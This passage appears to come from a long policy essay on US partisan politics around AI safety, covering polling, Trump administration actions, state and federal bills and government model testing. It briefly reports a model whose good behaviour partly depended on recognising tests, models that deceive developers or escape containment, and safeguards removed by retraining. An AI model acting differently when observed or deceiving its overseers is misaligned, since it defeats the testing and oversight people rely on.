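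The order also tied safety testing to a Democratic president and to progressive ideas about equality. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. The repeal is weak evidence of hostility to safety testing, because Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders at the same time and had called AI dangerous in 2024.

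In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that directed federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts the models. Conservatives had a legitimate grievance. In February 2024 Google's image generator had drawn America's founders and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races, and Google apologised and temporarily stopped it from drawing people. Several studies have also found that chatbots tend to lean left on political questionnaires.

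This grievance matters for safety because companies use much the same training to stop a model from insulting people and to stop it from explaining how to build a weapon. Someone who dislikes the first result may distrust the second, especially if companies call both "safety". But the order did not reject technical checks in general, since an agency can hardly know whether a model is neutral without testing it.

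### Trump's disputes with Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favour it. In early 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic a radical left company, and the Pentagon tried to label it a security risk. The Pentagon argued, defensibly, that elected officials rather than a contractor should decide how the armed forces lawfully use a tool. The dispute was about limits that Anthropic set on its customers, not about whether AI might escape control.

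On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea. Trump responded two days later, accusing Democrats of stoking panic and listing fear of AI alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for rules that could bankrupt them. They may expect the rules to hurt smaller rivals more. They may also be sincere, because a company that slows down alone loses business to the others, so it has reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Trump also argued that any slowdown would help China. Jensen Huang agreed that the alarm was excessive. He heads the chipmaker Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down.

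Sacks blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. AI ethics researchers also complain of an organised network that placed its sympathisers in influential positions, but they think it helps AI companies, whereas Sacks links it to Democrats.

### Conservatives who want stricter rules

Several prominent Republicans disagree with Trump about AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Governor Ron DeSantis have pressed for stricter rules. In 2025 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, saying nobody knew what AI would be capable of by then. The Senate removed the plan from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That October Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Presidents Obama and Biden, both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing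 superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

These conservatives have their own concerns about AI, including chatbots that harm children and the loss of jobs. Many distrust technology companies that they accuse of censoring the right, and some religious conservatives object to any attempt to build something greater than human beings. Most of their voters agree with them. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports that only 13% of 2024 Trump voters wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies.

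### The argument over handing decisions to AI

A dispute in November 2026 over handing decisions to AI did not follow party lines. Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expected people to hand decisions over to superintelligent AI and thought they should in many cases. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

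Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports for Newsweek that Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and distinguished letting AI govern people from letting it carry out a task. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

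Some employees' expectations are not company policy, and Anthropic's competitors gain if customers distrust it. The accusation that a company known for safety wants too little control over AI could still do lasting damage, because critics had mostly accused safety advocates of wanting too much. Keeping AI under human control is also one of the few aims that Democrats and Republicans support about equally.

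### Opinion by party

The table compares the parties on seven questions from 2026. Its figures come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), Pew Research Center (2026) and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters. The question about speed comes from an AP-NORC poll that Labow describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Quotation marks show the pollsters' exact words, and the other entries are paraphrases.

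| Source and month | Question (answer counted) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" (safety, not innovation) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Navigator Research, October | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? (more) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | "How worried are you that you could lose your job" or hours to AI? (very or somewhat) | 37% | 21% | 16 |
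| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Would you "(oppose) or (support) the construction of new data centers in your area?" (oppose) | 57% | 38% | 19 |
| Pew Research Center, June | Is it important for the US to be the leader in AI? (important) | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Labow, September | How fast is AI developing in the US? (too quickly) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| *Trump and AI*, September | "Do you approve or disapprove of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy?" (approve) | 4% | 40% | 36 |

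On the climate questions that Pew asked in March 2026, the partisan gaps ranged from 38 to 56 points. The gaps on AI are much smaller and resemble those on nuclear power. Only the question that names Trump has a gap close to those on climate, and even there Republican support is limited. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure.

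That poll took place one to two days after Trump's posts about a hoax, so most Republicans had not immediately adopted his view. In surveys by Navigator, a progressive polling project, total support for regulation has risen slightly, from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, found a rise from 61% in March to 64% in September. But stable totals don't rule out growing division, as the carbon-pricing experiment showed.

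Pollsters disagree about which party voters trust on AI. Rasmussen describes a significant Democratic advantage. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. The Times published its poll the day after Trump's posts, and Rasmussen surveyed people later that week, so the posts may explain part of the difference. The answer options probably matter more. AP-NORC let people reject both parties, and 39% did, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% Republicans. An NBC News poll from March, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), found much the same, with Republicans on 20% and Democrats on 19%. If AI were as strongly coded as climate change, one party would presumably have a clear lead.

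Trump voters differ from other Americans most clearly on competition with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether to risk falling behind other countries to reduce that danger, and Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Change Research, 2026) found in April that a majority would choose stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead.

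Accepting the danger from AI but fearing China more is an ordinary disagreement about which danger is worse, not solution aversion. A treaty that also bound China would resolve much of that disagreement. Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax is closer to solution aversion, since he makes it while objecting to the cost of regulation.

### Local and national officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected town and county officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI to wide public attention. The share of Democrats who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84%, and the share of Republicans from 43% to 68%. The partisan gap halved from 32 points to 16, so attention alone evidently doesn't make a risk partisan.

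Officials of both parties expected similar effects from AI, including more surveillance and misinformation and fewer jobs. They disagreed more about remedies, such as higher corporate taxes and audits of hiring software. Parties with different ideas about government would disagree about those remedies anyway. The officials showed little of the disagreement over facts seen in the climate change debate.

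Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump clarified the ideological alignments on AI when he sided with companies against state regulation. So far he seems to have clarified politicians' positions more than voters'. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that neither his administration nor Congress was taking the risks seriously enough. Solar power was in a similar position when Congress cut its tax credit in 2025.

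Officials may follow their party more closely in future. In 2023, 52% of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. If Tappin and Mckay are right about party cues, that makes them relatively easy for party leaders to sway.

### The dispute over strategy

Safety advocates disagree about whether and how they can keep AI from reaching the same partisan deadlock as climate change. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger compares AI safety to climate change in the 1980s, when most people had not yet taken sides. His main advice is to find allies in both parties, including congressional staff and analysts at conservative think tanks, and to keep looking for them after a split begins. He also warns against proposing badly designed bills, because a defeat gives opponents something to rally around. The reviewer of his longer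 report on the same history doubted that environmentalists could have found willing Republicans. AI safety advocates have less reason to doubt that they can find some, since the Republicans Hawley, Blackburn and DeSantis already want stricter rules.

Heninger also advises movements to avoid taking positions on subjects outside their original purpose. Some advocates go further and argue that AI safety should not take up a second cause of any kind. They accept that the movement must be political about its own subject, for example when it asks for treaties or limits on computing power. But they think someone who warns that AI might kill everyone and then argues constantly about housing or immigration gives listeners a reason to doubt the warning, and also drives away people who agree only about AI.

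This advice is easy to follow, but it may not achieve much. The 2009 carbon bill threatened the coal industry whatever the bill's supporters thought about other subjects, and strict AI rules would threaten some companies' profits in the same way. It is also hard to say which issues belong to AI safety. Some people on the left think AI is most likely to cause a catastrophe by giving a few people unchecked power, so they consider opposing concentrated power part of AI safety.

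Supporters of a mass movement think working through political insiders has failed to secure lasting gains. Transformer notes that Trump rescinded Biden's AI order and that the European Union has moved to weaken and delay its AI law. Leading the Future, a group of political funds, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and oppose those who don't. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says climate groups succeeded with very different tactics because they agreed on one goal. The groups worried about AI, from screenwriters to researchers who fear extinction, have not agreed on one.

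Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expects a popular movement to adopt misguided proposals and to tie serious organisations to protesters whom the public sees as cranks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, says the movement's possible allies can't agree on the facts about data centres' water use. The protest group PauseAI US tries to avoid both problems by admitting anyone who supports its proposals and keeping its message bipartisan.

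Data centres may be the best subject for a broad coalition. In Annenberg's survey, Republicans opposed a new one in their area by 38% to 28%, and Democrats opposed it by 57% to 17%. But a company that loses one site can train the same model somewhere else, so a successful local campaign might do nothing for safety.

Other advocates believe that AI will become partisan whatever they do. They expect automation to first threaten office workers and professionals, many of whom vote Democratic, while business owners and manual workers, who lean Republican, gain from cheap AI services. They conclude that safety advocates should join the left early, while they can still influence its demands.

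Some of the polling fits this prediction. Among people who work, about 51% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans in Annenberg's survey worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. The gap was smaller in the Axios Harris Poll, where 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. Axios (2026) suggests that age is partly responsible, since younger people lean left and fear for entry-level jobs.

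Joining the left would be risky even if the prediction is right, because a Republican will be president until January 2029 and AI is advancing quickly. It could also make the prediction come true. Most Republican voters still want more regulation, but they might reconsider if the safety movement campaigned only with Democrats.

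## AI safety methods: what the earlier cases predict and what has happened

Many AI safeguards need only the consent of a few companies, whereas most of the earlier safeguards needed the consent of voters, legislators or millions of parents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have the most advanced American models. Each company can change how it trains or tests a model without asking the public. If the five regularities hold, ideological coding should have little effect on AI safeguards that companies find cheap or profitable. It should matter more for safeguards that need a law, which will usually include any that put a company behind its rivals.

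The table applies the regularities from the earlier cases to seven AI safety methods. Nearly all the results came before the regularities were formulated, so a match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

| Method | Whose agreement it needs | Who pays | Associated with | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and refusal training | The company | The company | Liberals, in the case of some refusals | Wide use where it improves the product | Held; refusals vary more |
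| Interpretability research | The company or a funder | Companies, governments, donors | Safety researchers | Little conflict | Held, but hardly tested |
| Government testing | The White House and companies | Taxpayers and companies | Biden, later national security | Survival with a narrower purpose | Held, with less independence |
| Tests for bias | Agencies, legislatures, employers | Developers and employers | Democrats (discrimination), Republicans (political slant) | Support depends on the stated purpose | Mostly held |
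| Frameworks, incident reports, audits | Legislatures and governors | Large developers | Safety groups and Democratic states | Reversal by a Republican federal government | Failed so far; three state laws stand |
| Limits on chips and Chinese models | The federal government | Chipmakers and users | Critics of China in both parties | Lasting support | Failed in part; chip limits loosened |
| Slowing development | Every leading company, or governments | Companies and customers | Safety groups and Anthropic | Almost none without a binding rule | One short delay, no joint limit |

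### Training models to follow instructions and refuse requests

A newly built language model only predicts how a text continues. If someone asks it for a cake recipe, it may reply with more questions about baking, because many web pages are lists of questions. Companies correct this in two steps. First, people write good answers for the model to imitate. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them, and further training makes the first model more likely to give high-scoring answers. The model learns to refuse requests in the same way, for example when raters prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making nerve gas.

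Training a model to follow instructions makes it worth buying. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. Every major chatbot now has this training, including Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI sells as an alternative to "woke" AI. Safeguards that benefit their users tend to spread even among people hostile to the politics associated with them, and this one has. Musk objects to some of the answers that other companies reward, but xAI uses the same method to reward different ones.

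Refusals mostly protect people other than the user, and each one may annoy a paying customer, so we expect companies to adopt them less evenly. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because it was producing sexualised images of real people on request, and xAI then tightened Grok's limits. Politics may have contributed to the loose limits, since Musk has long accused other companies of censorship. But a more permissive chatbot was also a way for xAI, a latecomer, to win users.

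### Interpretability research

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of judging the model only by its answers. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity that appeared when a model read about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about almost anything. Safety researchers hope to find patterns for deception in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic found that one of its models had patterns related to recognising tests. Suppressing them made the model misbehave somewhat more often, so part of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

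Companies can do this work without outside approval, and it costs little compared with training a model. It also has uses apart from preventing a catastrophe. President Trump's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025 on the same day as his order against "woke AI", called for investment in interpretability, partly because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. This fits the pattern that a party which doubts a risk will still support remedies with another use. A rule that kept a model off the market until researchers could explain its behaviour would be a harder test.

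### Government testing under three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models before release. Such tests often measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful. If 10% of novices using only a search engine can plan a step in making a toxin, and 25% can when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

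In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Yet the centre kept much of its work. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons among the dangers it would examine, and SSTI says it would still make voluntary agreements with developers. It also had to assess foreign AI systems.

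The centre dropped the word "safety" from its name and lost much of its focus on fairness. Three months before the renaming, Wired reported that NIST had told the institute's outside partners to drop references to AI safety and fairness and to work on reducing "ideological bias". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still saw the centre as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

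Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when its Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a team to study criminal misuse. Since a centre-left government also narrowed its institute's work, hostility to Democrats can't be the only explanation. Britain may have wanted to stay close to Washington. Three days before the renaming, both governments had declined to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris.

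The British institute still publishes results from its tests of dangerous abilities. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models faced no defenders and had their safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave them some extra access.

The American centre, CAISI, took its third name, CAISSI, after Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's role in the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Some of its technical work has continued through the name change. NIST reports that the centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and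 the centre is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a new test of chemistry risks that Scale AI developed with the centre.

However, the centre is less independent than before. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there. Around April, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help run the centre.

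Government testing continued even though the president revoked his predecessor's order on AI. This is a partial exception to the pattern of new governments reversing what the other party enacted. The testing centre's narrower purpose probably helped it survive more than its new name did. Neither change protected it from political control, because it depends, as the hepatitis B recommendation for newborns did, on officials whom the administration can replace.

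Closer control could mean that the White House wants weaker tests, or that it has begun to take testing more seriously. In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had breached several companies, it finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Two weeks after calling the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, Trump announced a voluntary safety pact following a meeting with AI executives (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). But the White House had not published the testing framework by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not judge how demanding it was.

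### Tests for bias

Many tests for bias compare how a system treats different groups. Suppose a hiring program recommends 40% of male applicants and 30% of equally qualified female ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign of discrimination. A tester can check for political slant in a similar way, by asking a model to defend each party's tax plan and seeing whether one defence is weaker or has more caveats.

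Support for a test depends on its purpose. Democratic and Republican local officials disagreed about audits of hiring software, while Trump's order on "woke AI" encourages checks for political slant. For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans about reasons for adjusting AI output. In both countries, people most supported adjustments for accuracy and safety, and were more cautious about adjustments to reduce bias or to portray society as it ought to be. Political ideology influenced views of those idealised portrayals more in the United States than in Germany.

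The survey does not isolate the effect of a test's purpose, because making a model safer and making it fairer are different tasks. A better experiment would describe the same audit to some people as a check for racial discrimination and to others as a check for political slant, and compare the answers by party.

In practice, companies have had the stronger commercial incentive to test for political slant. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests in autumn 2025, a few months after Trump's order made neutrality a condition of federal contracts. New York City has required yearly bias audits of many automated hiring tools since 2023, but researchers who checked 391 employers found only 18 published audits. Employers largely decide whether the law covers their software, so some of those without a published audit may have been complying. Since the city is heavily Democratic, this loophole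 explains the small number of audits better than ideological coding does.

### State laws on frameworks, incidents and audits

A safety framework is a company's published account of the dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Several companies wrote one before any law required it, and 16, including Meta and xAI, promised to write one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Companies can easily weaken these promises. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

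California made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. In 2024 its Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Prominent Democrats and AI companies had opposed the first bill, so party coding does not explain the veto. SB 53 differed from that bill in its terms as well as its name, so its success is not evidence that relabelling works on its own.

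New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

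All three states have Democratic governors and legislatures, but the laws also suit some companies. A company that already publishes a framework pays little to comply, and it gains if its rivals have to do the same. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. It is too early to say whether the laws reduce risk. A company can comply by publishing a vague framework, and nobody will know how thorough the Illinois audits are until they begin.

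### Federal pre-emption and the safety bills

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, but that margin overstates the opposition to it, because Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Republican leaders tried to add pre-emption to a defence bill later that year but failed, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

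The expected reversal of the Democratic states' laws has therefore not happened, partly because many Republicans also defend states' right to regulate. More recent proposals would replace state rules with federal ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models (Rozen and Shepardson, *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules*, 2026). The ban would have lasted three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and states could still have regulated how people use the models.

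The main safety bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of that draft. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors had narrowed the pre-emption, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill (Capitol Releases). The largest developers would have to publish frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new office in the Commerce Department. These incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). A model that deceives its developer to get around controls could also count.

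On 16 October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The table compares the two, using Hashim's account in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

| Provision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a federal licence | Certify themselves |
| Commerce Department standards for evaluators | Yes | No |
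| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden |
| Bar on states suspending a model over catastrophic risk | No | Yes |

Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by convincing a federal court that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would not have to defer to the department's judgement, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest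 and least demanding audits.

Hashim concedes that the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino also promised to revise the wording on pre-emption, which he called "not precise enough".

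A hearing in court would also protect a company from a government that wanted to punish it. Anthropic had reason to worry about that, since the Pentagon had tried to label it a security risk. Hashim thinks the dispute with the administration made the company more concerned with protecting itself. If so, the company's political coding weakened a safeguard it was promoting. But ordinary commercial interest could have produced the same draft, because any developer would prefer that the government find it hard to block its products.

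In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan reports that by September they were considering requiring companies to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes and letting the federal government block unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in court, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. The senators' plan would also override state AI laws. They disagreed over who should test the models.

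None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. A July poll found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*). But in September, the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was still in committee, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), but they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. The prediction that a law with support from both parties would outlast a change of government can't yet be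 judged.

### Chips and Chinese open-weight models

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to control than software because they are physical objects that few companies can make. In 2022 the Biden administration barred sales of the most advanced chips to China, mainly to slow its military development of AI. The limits reduce chipmakers' sales, but many safety advocates support them because fewer chips may also mean fewer developers racing to build dangerous systems.

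The earlier cases predict lasting support from both parties for limits on chip exports to China, because someone who dismisses the danger of an AI takeover can still want to keep chips from a military rival. That prediction has been only partly right. Trump tightened the limits in April 2025, then relaxed them that summer. In December he said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Many members of Congress from both parties objected. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Nvidia's interest in the Chinese market and the president's interest in revenue explain the change better than either party's coding of the risk does.

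Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download them, run them on their own computers and retrain them. A little retraining can remove the refusals that the developer put in. American companies adopt these models because they are cheap and work well. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

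Hostility to China has not stopped American companies from using these models, just as hostility to climate policy did not stop Texans from building solar farms. Here, though, the risky product is the one that saves users money, so the pattern works against the safeguard. The chairs also want more American open-weight models, whose refusals users could remove just as easily. Their national security argument is about where a model comes from, so it covers only part of what worries safety researchers.

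### Slowing development

A company that slows down alone bears most of the cost and removes only part of the danger. Suppose two companies would each lose $1 billion if both delayed their next model by six months, but one that delayed alone would lose $3 billion because customers would switch to its rival. Each might accept the $1 billion loss for safety but refuse the $3 billion one. A rival that refused to delay would also keep building models as dangerous as those the first company postponed. This limits the advantage of needing only a few companies' consent. Companies can adopt interpretability or instruction training one at a time, but a long delay requires an agreement or a law.

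What has happened mostly fits what the earlier cases predict. No leading company paused training after the open letter of March 2023 called for it. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that stopping would not help if competitors carried on.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones.

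The prediction that almost nobody would slow down without a binding rule was therefore slightly too pessimistic. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, as does work at other companies.

On the same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

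perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gave to the word that came next)

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to each correct next word. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Companies could agree not to go below a certain perplexity on a shared set of texts until safeguards were ready.

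Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. That can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Limits were simpler to apply in the sulphur market, because a power plant's emissions can be measured in tons at the chimney.

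Even a good measure would need someone to enforce it. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, and Chinese developers would have little reason to join an agreement between American companies. A law or treaty could solve both problems, but it would need the support of politicians, including President Trump.
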